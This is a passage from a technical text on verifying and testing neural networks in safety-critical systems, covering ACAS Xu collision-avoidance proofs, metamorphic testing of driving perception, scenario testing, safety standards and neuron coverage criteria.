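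Once the tester has stored the outputs, checking another property takes almost no extra time. The tester can also run the cases on the computer that the aircraft will use, which removes the risk that the verifier and the product round numbers differently. The method works for any kind of network because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

But the result applies only to a product that includes the rounding step. With 41 values for a full circle, the angles are 9 degrees apart. At a distance of 50,000 feet, 9 degrees spans almost 8,000 feet, and the system gives the same advice across that width. Rounding also removes the network's ability to adjust smoothly between table entries, which according to Katz and colleagues sometimes let a network outperform the table. Jia and Rinard consider the loss acceptable because using the nearest table entry gave effective advice in earlier simulations.

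Rounding also affects which cases a property covers. Property 9 applies when the intruder's direction is between −0.40 and −0.14 radians, but a reading of −0.40 rounds to −0.47, which is outside this range. Jia and Rinard checked the 60 grid points inside the region for this property. A complete check must also include the points outside the region that readings inside it can round to.

Enumeration becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Five inputs with 40 values each give about 100 million cases, while ten give about 10^16. Enumeration could still handle larger collision-avoidance systems, though. Christensen and colleagues say the full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified versions they studied. If Jia and Rinard's grid grew by that factor, checking their large network would take about 2.4 hours.

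### Correct advice can still end in a collision

All the properties so far are open-loop and cover only parts of the input range. The region for property 3 is about one part in 40 million of the range over which a network operates. Even complete coverage would not show whether following the advice prevents a collision, which is a closed-loop property.

The repaired braking network shows the difference. It satisfies its specification at every reading in the region. Suppose that in each time step the distance falls by 0.1 × *v*, and that braking reduces *v* by 0.1. A vehicle that starts braking at v = 1 then travels

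0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1) = 0.55

before it stops. But at top speed the network brakes only when *d* is below 0.225, so the vehicle always hits the obstacle. The proof is correct, but the specification requires braking too late.

Bak and Tran looked for such failures in ACAS Xu under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A failure under these conditions can't be caused by imperfect sensors or a slow response.

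Their method, called backward reachability, starts from the collisions and works back in time.

1. It divides all the near-collision states into small cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn they would have been making.
3. It runs the networks on rounded versions of these earlier states and discards any state where they would have advised a different turn.
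4. It repeats the last two steps from the states that remain. If none remain, the system can't reach that collision. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

Starting the search from collisions saves work because collisions make up a tiny part of all possible encounters. The rounding could produce a path that the original system would never follow, so Bak and Tran replay each encounter they find with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If no collision occurs, they search again with a finer grid.

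The search usually found a real collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft can't get out of the way in time. The collision may result from the system's limited range rather than a fault in its advice.

In another case, which is harder to justify, the intruder is approaching from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the networks advise a turn back into danger. A system like this could reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

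In a third case, the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the collision. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range, and its advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. A metamorphic test could look for this fault with little computation, since the advice should be the same at both values.

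Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was only 0.07, so a single batch would have about a 93% chance of finding none. The collisions found by simulation were also less varied. In the same-altitude encounters, none involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

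### Where the closed-loop system was safe

Since many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the speed of the aircraft carrying the system. Using a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

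This safe range is of little practical use because it corresponds to about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet between checks, and the near-collision zone is only 1,000 feet across. The proof therefore doesn't strictly exclude a near collision between checks. Bak and Tran say the method can be extended to cover continuous time.

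They had more success at lower speeds when they fixed the speeds of both the aircraft and the intruder. With the aircraft at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier method needed 227 hours of processor time at the same speeds for a similar system with smaller networks. But an operator can't choose the intruder's speed, so such a proof covers only a small part of normal operation.

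These results show that a network can satisfy most of a list of reasonable open-loop properties and still guide an aircraft into a collision. They concern an early prototype, so later versions of ACAS Xu may not have the same faults.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Under aviation standards for ordinary software, developers are expected to write requirements first and then trace each part of the program back to them. This is hard to do for machine learning, where much of the behaviour comes from data. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers have shown that some machine-learning systems can meet the existing rules up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality. The usual methods are not sufficient for more critical systems.

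The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on how it expects to certify such systems. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the paper adds steps for training and checking a model to the usual development process. Developers must quantify how well the model will perform on new data, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably throughout its operational design domain, including in rare cases. Statistical testing alone is not enough to meet these requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance, and a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group is preparing a standard called AS6983.

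Christensen and colleagues propose to meet EASA's objectives with what they call a safety net. They run a collision-avoidance network on every point of the lookup table's grid and store in a small table the cases where its advice is wrong. During flight, the system checks this small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point. In their best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the cases right, and the combined system for horizontal advice is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table.

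For an earlier version of the safety net, the researchers used verifiers to prove agreement across whole boxes of readings, including those between grid points. This guarantee is stronger, but they obtained it only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

Both versions treat the lookup table as the specification. If the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net reproduces that advice, so the developer still needs closed-loop evidence that the table is safe.

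### Why verification was worth it here

Verification was feasible mainly because the networks had few inputs, which made enumeration possible and kept the verifiers' task manageable. The inputs are also physical quantities, so engineers could judge whether a violation mattered.

The designers made verification easier by dividing the task among 45 networks. Each proof then involved only 300 neurons and five inputs, and developers could check many networks at the same time.

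The lookup table was another unusual advantage because it gave testers a correct answer for every grid point, at least by the designers' own standard, so nobody had to label examples. Few machine-learning projects start with a complete table of correct outputs, and those that do rarely need a network unless memory is short.

The closed-loop analysis was possible because simple equations describe how an aircraft moves during a steady turn. Calculating backwards from a collision in city traffic would be much harder, because the result also depends on how other drivers react.

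Finally, ten days of computing is a small effort compared with the harm it could prevent by finding a fault in a system that many aircraft may carry for years. If developers retrain a network to fix such a fault, they can repeat all 186 checks with current tools in at most six hours.

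## Camera and lidar perception in safety-critical systems

The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers, and an engineer knows what each one means. A driving system starts from raw sensor data. One colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains more than six million numbers. A lidar, which measures distances by timing pulses of laser light, can deliver over a million points a second. Perception is the part of the system that turns this data into a list of objects and their positions.

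### Why no condition on pixels defines a pedestrian

To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, a verifier would need a definition of which pixel values show a pedestrian. The same person produces different values at noon and at night, and shifting a striped shirt by one pixel can turn black pixels white. A person in the road and a life-size poster on the back of a bus can produce identical pixels. A rule that sorted all images correctly would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the developer could use it instead of the network.

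Engineers can instead state the requirement in terms of the world. They might require the system to detect, within 0.3 seconds, any person less than 50 metres away and at least half visible. A tester can check this wherever the positions of the people are known. Somebody has to label the people in a recording, but not in a simulator, where the tester placed them. A verifier still can't use the requirement, because it isn't stated in terms of the numbers that the network receives.

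Without a precise definition of a pedestrian, proofs and adversarial searches usually start from individual labeled pictures. Coverage measurement and metamorphic testing don't need such a definition. A metamorphic tester can rely on the fact that darkening a picture doesn't add or remove pedestrians, but the altered picture has to be realistic.

*Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) gives metamorphic relations for object detectors. If the tester flips a picture, the detector should find the same objects in the mirrored positions. If the tester adds an object that hides no others, the number of detections should rise. Flipping road images needs care because a mirrored street has traffic on the wrong side and reversed lettering. A detector built for one country could fail on these images without ever failing in service.

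### Rain, fog and snow on recorded roads

The best-known metamorphic tests of driving models concern steering. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Each network receives camera images and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees either way. The researchers altered recorded images in nine ways, including changing the brightness, rotating or blurring the image, and adding fog or rain.

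Requiring exactly the same angle would be too strict, because a car can follow a lane safely with slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues accepted the output θₜ on an altered image if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the human label for the original image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images and λ sets the tolerance. Unlike most metamorphic relations, this one needs a label. It is also more lenient towards less accurate networks. If 25 degrees counts as 1 in these errors, as it does in the networks' outputs, then λ = 5 allows the most accurate network to be wrong by 12.5 degrees and the least accurate by 17.7.

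At this tolerance, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations, including 4,448 for fog and 741 for rain. One network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the fog violations, so most of the total came from one network under one effect. The counts also depend on the tolerance, λ, and raising it from 1 to 10 cut the rain violations from 6,133 to 63.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported violations by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. That rate is low, but they were judging their own tool, and checking that the steering was safe doesn't show that the fog looked real. For simple changes such as rotation, they also excluded any alteration that greatly changed the network's average error. This sensibly removes large rotations, which may change the correct steering angle, but it would also remove a brightness level at which the network fails on almost every image.

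Retraining one network on two-thirds of the foggy and rainy images reduced its error on the remaining foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10. Those images had the same artificial fog as the training images, so the network could still do poorly in real fog.

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object that DeepTest simulates rain by drawing lines over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the picture. When a network fails on such an image, the tester can't tell whether the network or the image is at fault. Zhang and colleagues instead trained an image generator on Udacity's sunny recordings and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. The generator compresses a sunny image into a code that should describe the road and its surroundings, then produces a snowy or rainy image from that code.

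DeepRoad compares the steering angles on the original and generated images, so it needs no labels. These are the numbers of images on which the angle changed by more than the tolerance:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

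Rwightman was by far the most stable model in generated bad weather, although the other two had ranked above it in the competition. Accuracy in sunshine was therefore a poor predictor of stability in those conditions.

Autumn's result for rain looks suspicious, because quadrupling the tolerance removed no violations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use earlier frames. The generated images may also contribute to the poor result. Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent movement between frames, and a generator that redraws each frame separately could add movement that wouldn't appear in real footage.

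The DeepRoad team judged the realism of its images by eye. It also removed every rainy frame in which a wiper crossed the windscreen, so the generator had no wipers to learn from, although drivers normally use them in heavy rain.

Later tools check realism more carefully. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a tool that adds fog to images and then runs a separate validator on each one. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) limits generated changes, such as snow or a narrower lane, to conditions within the operational design domain. In the evaluation of *AutoMT* (2025), people rated 118 generated tests and found most realistic, but criticised one with an added roadside light as blurry and unnaturally smooth.

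Even with perfect images, a test on recorded driving can't show whether steering errors matter, because the recorded car stays on its course whatever the network outputs. An error that turns a car 2 degrees off course at 20 metres per second makes it drift sideways by 20 × sin 2° ≈ 0.7 metres each second. The car drifts 3.5 centimetres if the next frame corrects the error after a twentieth of a second, but about 2 metres, possibly into the next lane, if the error lasts three seconds. A count of bad frames doesn't distinguish a single bad frame from one that is part of a longer error.

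### Stray lidar points outside the road

Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, controls real vehicles. In early 2018, researchers tested the component that finds obstacles in its lidar data. The component first uses a map to discard points outside the drivable area, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles. The researchers therefore used the metamorphic relation that adding a few points outside the drivable area should never make an obstacle inside it disappear.

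Each experiment used 1,000 frames drawn at random from Baidu's recordings, with extra lidar points scattered outside the drivable area. With 10 extra points, the system detected fewer obstacles in 2.7% of frames, and in one frame it no longer detected a pedestrian. The share of frames with fewer detected obstacles rose to 12.1% with 100 extra points and 33.5% with 1,000. A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points added less than 1%.

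The true violation rates may be higher, because the researchers compared only the number of obstacles. If the system missed a pedestrian but also detected a car that wasn't there, the count stayed the same and the frame passed.

Dust, insects and sensor noise can cause stray points, but probably not ones spread at random through the whole space. Some of the added points may have been behind walls, where no laser pulse could reach. This lack of realism matters less here than in the steering tests, because the component is specified to ignore such points. Losing an obstacle is therefore a fault wherever the added points come from, and realism affects only how often the fault would occur on the road.

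Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested retraining the network with augmented data, which may make it less sensitive to stray points. But if the map filter had removed all of those points, the network would have received the same data both times, so it is also worth testing the filter separately.

The effect on a vehicle is harder to judge. The tests did not include radar or the later stage that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, and either could make up for a brief loss. Losses in successive frames are unlikely to be independent, because whatever causes one may still be there in the next frame. An obstacle would therefore probably vanish from five particular frames in a row more often than once in 70 million times, which is the rate if it vanished from 2.7% of frames independently.

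Other studies apply the same approach to more sensors and conditions. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, found that changing the brightness of part of a scene made Apollo's camera module detect obstacles inconsistently. *LiRTest* applies weather effects and geometric changes to lidar data.

### From missed frames to a crash

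In March 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, without slowing down. The supplier of its lidar said the sensor could image her clearly, but that the decision to brake was up to the rest of the system. A good sensor is therefore not enough to prevent a crash. Many perception errors, however, do no harm.

The same detection rate can lead to a safe stop or a collision, depending on when the misses occur. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Its detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, during which the car travels 20 metres. If the misses begin when the pedestrian is 60 metres away, the car starts braking at 40 metres and stops with 15 metres to spare. If they begin at 40 metres, it starts braking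 at 20 metres and hits the pedestrian at √(400 − 320) ≈ 9 metres per second.

The repaired braking network also tolerates some perception errors much better than others. At a true distance of d = 0.2 and a speed of v = 0.5, it brakes if perception overestimates the distance by less than 0.2. At v = 1, an overestimate of 0.025 is enough to prevent braking. A perception team needs such limits to decide which errors count as faults. It also needs a limit on false detections, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

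### Letting the model drive

A tester can run the system in a closed loop to see what an error leads to. This is especially useful for end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into driving decisions without a separate perception component. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two that researchers often use. UniAD learns perception, prediction and planning together in one network, while VAD is designed for easier deployment and works without lidar.

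*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests both models in simulated traffic with generated camera images. In ordinary traffic, each scored above 0.8 on two measures of driving performance. When the testers added vehicles that created dangerous situations, performance dropped markedly. At one intersection, VAD took no evasive action and caused a collision.

These tests capture harm better than tests on recorded images do, but not every collision is the model's fault. If another car swerves into the vehicle's path from a metre away, even an excellent driver will crash. Testers should therefore check whether a competent driver could have avoided each collision.

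The choice of measure also matters. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses the share of routes that the model finishes in time without a collision or traffic violation, along with a driving score:

score = average over routes of (share of route completed × penalty factors for infractions)

For example, a car that completes 90% of a route and commits two infractions with factors of 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315. Averaging scores across routes can hide rare disasters. If a model drives 99 routes perfectly and scores 0 on one because it kills somebody, its driving score is 0.99.

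### Scenarios across the operational design domain

Scenario testing applies closed-loop tests systematically. Engineers describe situations that can occur in the operational design domain and decide which details to vary. For example, in a scenario where a child steps out from behind a parked van, they might vary the child's speed, the gap to the car, the light and the state of the road. Ten such details with five values each give about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) combinations.

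Testers can draw combinations at the frequencies they expect on the road to estimate the failure rate in the simulator. They can also use a search algorithm that moves towards near misses, which finds failures faster but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Spieker and Gotlieb also propose searching for the smallest change to an image that makes a vision model fail. A developer could use such a search to decide how much fog the operational design domain should allow.

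A change in the operational design domain requires new tests even when the task seems the same. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network trained on German traffic signs that classified 96.5% of German signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs. These figures exclude types of sign that don't appear in the German data.

Simulators differ from real roads. For example, they may leave out reflections on wet asphalt or make pedestrians walk too predictably. A failure in simulation may therefore never occur on the road, and a system that passes every simulated test may still fail there. To measure the difference, testers can stage some of the same scenarios on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. If the outcomes agree, testers have more reason to trust the simulator in similar scenarios.

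Road driving can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate, but it takes too long to provide all the evidence. By the rule of three, showing that a system causes at most one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres requires about 300 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash, and a major software update may mean starting again.

### How far proofs reach

Proofs about perception cover very small input regions. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, a network recognises 20 kinds of indoor object in images of 32 by 56 pixels. The verifier has to prove that the network's answer stays the same when the camera turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees, or moves along one axis by up to about 0.00001 metres, a distance that a car at 20 metres per second travels in half a microsecond.

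MetaRoom uses a detailed 3D scan to calculate the range of values each pixel can take during the camera's movement. The verifier then checks every combination of values within these ranges, including many that no camera position would produce. This makes the property harder to prove than one limited to images the camera could capture.

For one view of one object, covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 proofs, since each proof covers movement in both directions. Covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000 proofs, and covering every combination of the two would take 100 million.

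Another benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a popular object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be verified is that at least one of 845 candidate boxes still identifies the same object after small pixel changes. Proving this doesn't rule out false detections elsewhere in the image.

A generative model can reduce the number of inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance *p* from the centre line and its heading error θ. Researchers trained a generator G to draw the camera's view from *p*, θ and two further numbers, z₁ and z₂, which represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller f gives a single network with four inputs, so a verifier can try to prove statements of the form

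for every (p, θ) in S and every (z₁, z₂) in Z, f(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)) lies in Y

where S is a range of aircraft states, Z is the permitted range of z₁ and z₂, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The proof can then cover a whole range of aircraft positions instead of tiny changes around one photograph. In the benchmark, the output must stay within a margin of a simpler linear formula.

The proof applies to the real aircraft only if the generator can produce every image the camera might capture in those states, or one close enough that the controller responds in nearly the same way. For example, the proof doesn't cover puddles if the generator can't produce images of them. Here, two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 have to represent every difference in light, weather, tyre marks and dirt on the lens.

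A tester can check this assumption, but only on a sample of photographs, by taking them at known positions and searching for the closest images the generator can produce. In another benchmark, one network generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier must prove that a second network estimates this distance correctly. The developers trained the two networks together, so both may have learned the same mistakes.

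### Attacks on signs and sensors

An attacker can affect what a car perceives without access to its computer. Stickers or printed patterns can make a sign harder to recognise. Bright light can dazzle a camera, and well-timed laser pulses can create false lidar points.

Attacking a model with a sticker on a sign is harder than changing a digital image, because the sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and it can't alter the sky behind the sign. A test that changes every pixel independently therefore assumes a stronger attacker than someone with a sticker. It may also miss a large, obvious patch, because such tests usually limit how much each pixel can change.

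*UniAda* (2026) presents an attack on end-to-end driving models and evaluates it on seven simulated and seven real videos. Video tests can measure how far an attack shifts a model's outputs, but closed-loop tests are needed to find out whether the car would crash.

Physical attacks belong in the threat model when somebody can reach the road or the sensors and has a reason to interfere. The tester should also ask whether the attacker has an easier option. A vandal who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove it, which endangers human drivers too, and a protester who wants to stop a driverless taxi can stand in front of it. Attacks on perception need more attention when one pattern could affect every car that runs the same machine-learning model, or when people wouldn't notice the interference. For a slow vehicle in a guarded warehouse, tests with dirty lenses and poor lighting are probably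 more useful.

### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers malfunctions. But a camera network can miss a pedestrian in low sun without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

Under ISO 21448, developers have to identify hazards that arise from the system's limitations or from foreseeable misuse, and find the conditions that trigger them. They have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, argue that the remaining risk from these is low enough, and continue monitoring after release. The standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which fall under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

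ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Developers who follow it must derive the model's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, show that the training and test data suit these requirements, and then combine the test results and other evidence into a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy for all pedestrian detectors, so developers have to justify their own limits.

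### A mix of methods for perception

For most driving systems, closed-loop scenario tests deserve the largest share of the effort, because they show whether perception errors lead to collisions. Developers also need labeled recordings from every important part of the operational design domain, and should report results separately for conditions such as night and rain and for different groups of pedestrians. Metamorphic tests can extend these recordings with little effort, especially when the relation follows from the component's specification, as in the Apollo tests. When a generated image causes a failure, testers should try to reproduce the failure with real sensor data before using it to estimate risk.

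Formal verification is better suited to the stages after perception, where the system works with a few meaningful numbers. A developer could prove that an emergency brake always engages when the measured distance and speed cross a limit, and then use tests to estimate how often those measurements are wrong. The proof would not cover obstacles that perception misses.

No current method can prove that a system detects every pedestrian, or that its developers have thought of every dangerous scenario. Where the evidence is weak, a developer can restrict the operational design domain so that errors do less harm. With the same brakes and a one-second delay in detecting a pedestrian, a shuttle limited to 20 kilometres per hour can stop within about 7.5 metres, while the car at 20 metres per second needs 45 metres.

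## Coverage criteria and what they predict

A team with 10,000 test images needs to know whether the images exercise the model widely or repeat the same few situations. Many programmers address a similar problem by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that at least one test runs. Coverage is informative because a faulty line can't cause a wrong answer until it runs. If the tests run 60% of the lines, they provide no evidence about the other 40%, but a programmer can read those lines and work out which inputs would reach them.

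Low coverage is much stronger evidence of a poor test suite than high coverage is of a good one. A test can run a faulty line and still get the right answer. For example, a calculator that adds instead of multiplying still gives 4 for 2 × 2. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl report in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that even in ordinary programs, a test suite's coverage is weakly linked to the faults it finds.

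### Counting neurons

In 2017 the developers of DeepXplore, a testing tool, proposed neuron coverage as the equivalent measure for neural networks. For a test suite T and a network with a set of neurons N,

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with aₙ(x) > t for at least one test x in T) / |N|

where aₙ(x) is the output of neuron n on the input x, and t is a threshold, often 0.

The analogy with code partly holds for the braking network. If every test has *d* + *v* at or below 1, then h2 is always 0 and its faulty weight of 4 never affects the score. Neuron coverage is then 50%, which correctly indicates that the tests are incomplete.

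A single test with d = 0.1 and v = 0.95 gives h1 = 0.85 and h2 = 0.05, so neuron coverage is 100%. The score is 0.55, so the system brakes and the test passes. Fourteen random tests from the region where braking is required have about a 96% chance of reaching 100% coverage and less than a 5% chance of including a failure.

The repair left both hidden neurons unchanged, so any test suite has the same neuron coverage on the repaired network as on the faulty one. A buyer therefore can't use neuron coverage to tell which network is safe.

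### Finer criteria

DeepGauge, published in 2018, added several criteria that use more of each neuron's range. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, set out the definitions:

| Criterion | What the tester counts | Divided by |
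|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections that at least one test reaches, after dividing each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections | k × number of neurons |
| Boundary coverage | Neurons that some test takes above their recorded maximum, plus neurons that some test takes below their recorded minimum | 2 × number of neurons |
| Strong-activation coverage | Neurons that some test takes above their recorded maximum | Number of neurons |
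| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test | Number of neurons |

Ten-section coverage does better than neuron coverage on the braking network, provided the tester measures the range of h2 inside the required region. That range is 0 to 0.2, so the top section is 0.18 to 0.2. A test reaches it only if *d* + *v* is at least 1.18, and the vehicle fails to brake at every such reading in the region, so any test set with full coverage exposes the fault. Random testing would need about 1,500 draws for a 95% chance of reaching that section, more than the 898 needed to hit the fault, so the benefit comes from aiming tests at the section that none has reached.

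This advantage disappears if the tester measures the range over all possible inputs, where h2 runs from 0 to 1. Ten tests at top speed, with distances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, then reach every section of both neurons. Only the first two tests are in the region where braking is required, and the system brakes in both.

Training data can mislead the tester in the same way. Suppose the data come from the required region but never take h2 above 0.15. No reading that keeps h2 within the recorded range fails, so a suite can cover all ten sections of that range without finding the fault. Strong-activation coverage requires a test that takes h2 above 0.15, but the reading d = 0.16, v = 1 meets that requirement without exposing the fault, because the system brakes there with a score of 0.1.

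Full boundary coverage is usually impossible for neurons whose output cannot go below 0, because if a neuron's recorded minimum is 0, no test can take it lower. For LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Usman and colleagues measured boundary coverage of 0.58% and strong-activation coverage of 1.16%. The first figure is exactly half the second, as it would be if no test took any neuron below its recorded minimum.

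### Showing that each neuron matters

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) comes from the testing of high-integrity software. It requires the tester to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if an obstacle is both close and approaching fast. One pair of tests could compare a close, fast obstacle with a distant, fast one, and another could compare the close, fast obstacle with a close, slow one.

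*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to neural networks. It treats a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. The tester needs two inputs such that going from one to the other changes both neurons but no other neuron in the condition's layer. A change can be a switch between active and inactive or a change in value by a specified amount. Either meaning can apply to either neuron, which gives four versions of the criterion.

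Meeting the strictest version exposes the braking fault if the score *y* is the decision and every test comes from the required region. To show that h2 matters, the tester needs two readings, one with h2 inactive and one with it active, where *y* is above 0 for only one of them. Since *y* is always above 0 when h2 is inactive, the reading with h2 active must be a failure. The repaired network has no such pair, so the tester can never meet this requirement. Coverage is then low because the fault is gone, but the tester would need a proof to know this, since a failed search could also mean that the search was too short.

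### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage is based on how much a network's neuron outputs for a test input differ from its outputs for the training data. The tester records these outputs, called an activation trace, for every training example. One version of the surprise score estimates how likely a new trace is, given the training traces. Another compares the new trace's distance from training traces of the same class with its distance from those of other classes. The tester then divides the range of scores into sections and counts how many the test suite reaches.

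On the braking network, the trace is the pair (h1, h2). If the training data include d = 0.1, v = 0.95, then a test at d = 0.1, v = 0.96 has a trace 0.014 away from that example's, while the trace of the failing reading d = 0.2, v = 1 is 0.16 away. Surprise is useful here, but an unusual input can have a distant trace even when the model handles it correctly.

With all the criteria described so far, adding a test can't lower the score, and the order of the tests doesn't affect it. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) treat both properties as core principles of coverage, and criticise a newer criterion called NLC for departing from them.

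### Coverage of the input domain

Testers can also measure coverage by situation instead of by neuron. For a driving system, they might list combinations of weather, lighting and road type from the operational design domain and check which ones the test suite includes. This doesn't show how the network works, but testers can use a gap such as "no tests on wet roads at night" to decide what data to collect.

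Dividing the braking region into ten ranges of distance and ten of speed gives 100 cells, one of which contains the whole faulty corner. The fault fills a third of that cell, so running one random test in each cell has a 33% chance of finding it, compared with 28% for 100 random tests drawn from the whole region. The gain is modest, but the method requires no access to the network.

Images have too many pixels for such a grid. Byun and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can turn those numbers back into an image. They divided each of *m* numbers into *k* ranges that hold equal shares of the training data, and defined

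coverage = (number of combinations that the suite reaches) / k^m

In their illustration with two numbers and ten ranges each, a set of 45 handwritten digits that left out every 2 and every 6 reached 34 of the 100 combinations. When they turned some of the missing combinations back into images, they got pictures of 2s and 6s, so the tester could see what was missing. But seven numbers with six ranges each give 279,936 combinations, and 10,000 tests can reach at most 3.6% of them.

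### Where the comparison with code fails

Unlike a line of code, which a programmer writes for a purpose, a neuron has no documented purpose, and the network's behaviour usually depends on many neurons at once. Byun and colleagues ask what it means for a neuron to remain uncovered and what a developer should do about it. Usman and colleagues point out that the neuron may be unnecessary, in which case the developer could remove it, or the tests may be inadequate. The developer can't tell from the coverage figure which of these is the case.

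A neuron's inactivity can cause a failure. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian because a neuron that should have responded stayed at 0. Similarly, ordinary software can fail because a programmer forgot to write a necessary check. Line coverage can't reveal this omission because it only measures whether existing lines were run.

Using a neuron once also gives little information about its behaviour. Usman and colleagues note that almost every test exercises almost every neuron of a network, but with different values. Programmers rely on coverage partly because they expect inputs that run the same code to succeed or fail together. But the braking readings d = 0.1, v = 0.95 and d = 0.2, v = 1 activate the same neurons, and only the second fails.

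The threshold for counting a neuron as active is also arbitrary. These are the figures that Usman and colleagues measured on the standard 10,000 test images for each network:

| Threshold | LeNet-1 (digits) | LeNet-5 (digits) | ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% |

ResNet20 looks far better tested than LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0.5, but worse tested at 0.75. A developer can also change the coverage figure without changing what the network does. If the braking network multiplied h2 by 10 and used a weight of 0.4 in place of 4, every score would stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.25 the test d = 0.1, v = 0.95 would cover both neurons instead of one. Coverage also depends on the type of neuron. Byun and colleagues point out that at a threshold of 0, a single input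 gives nearly 100% coverage of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are always above 0.

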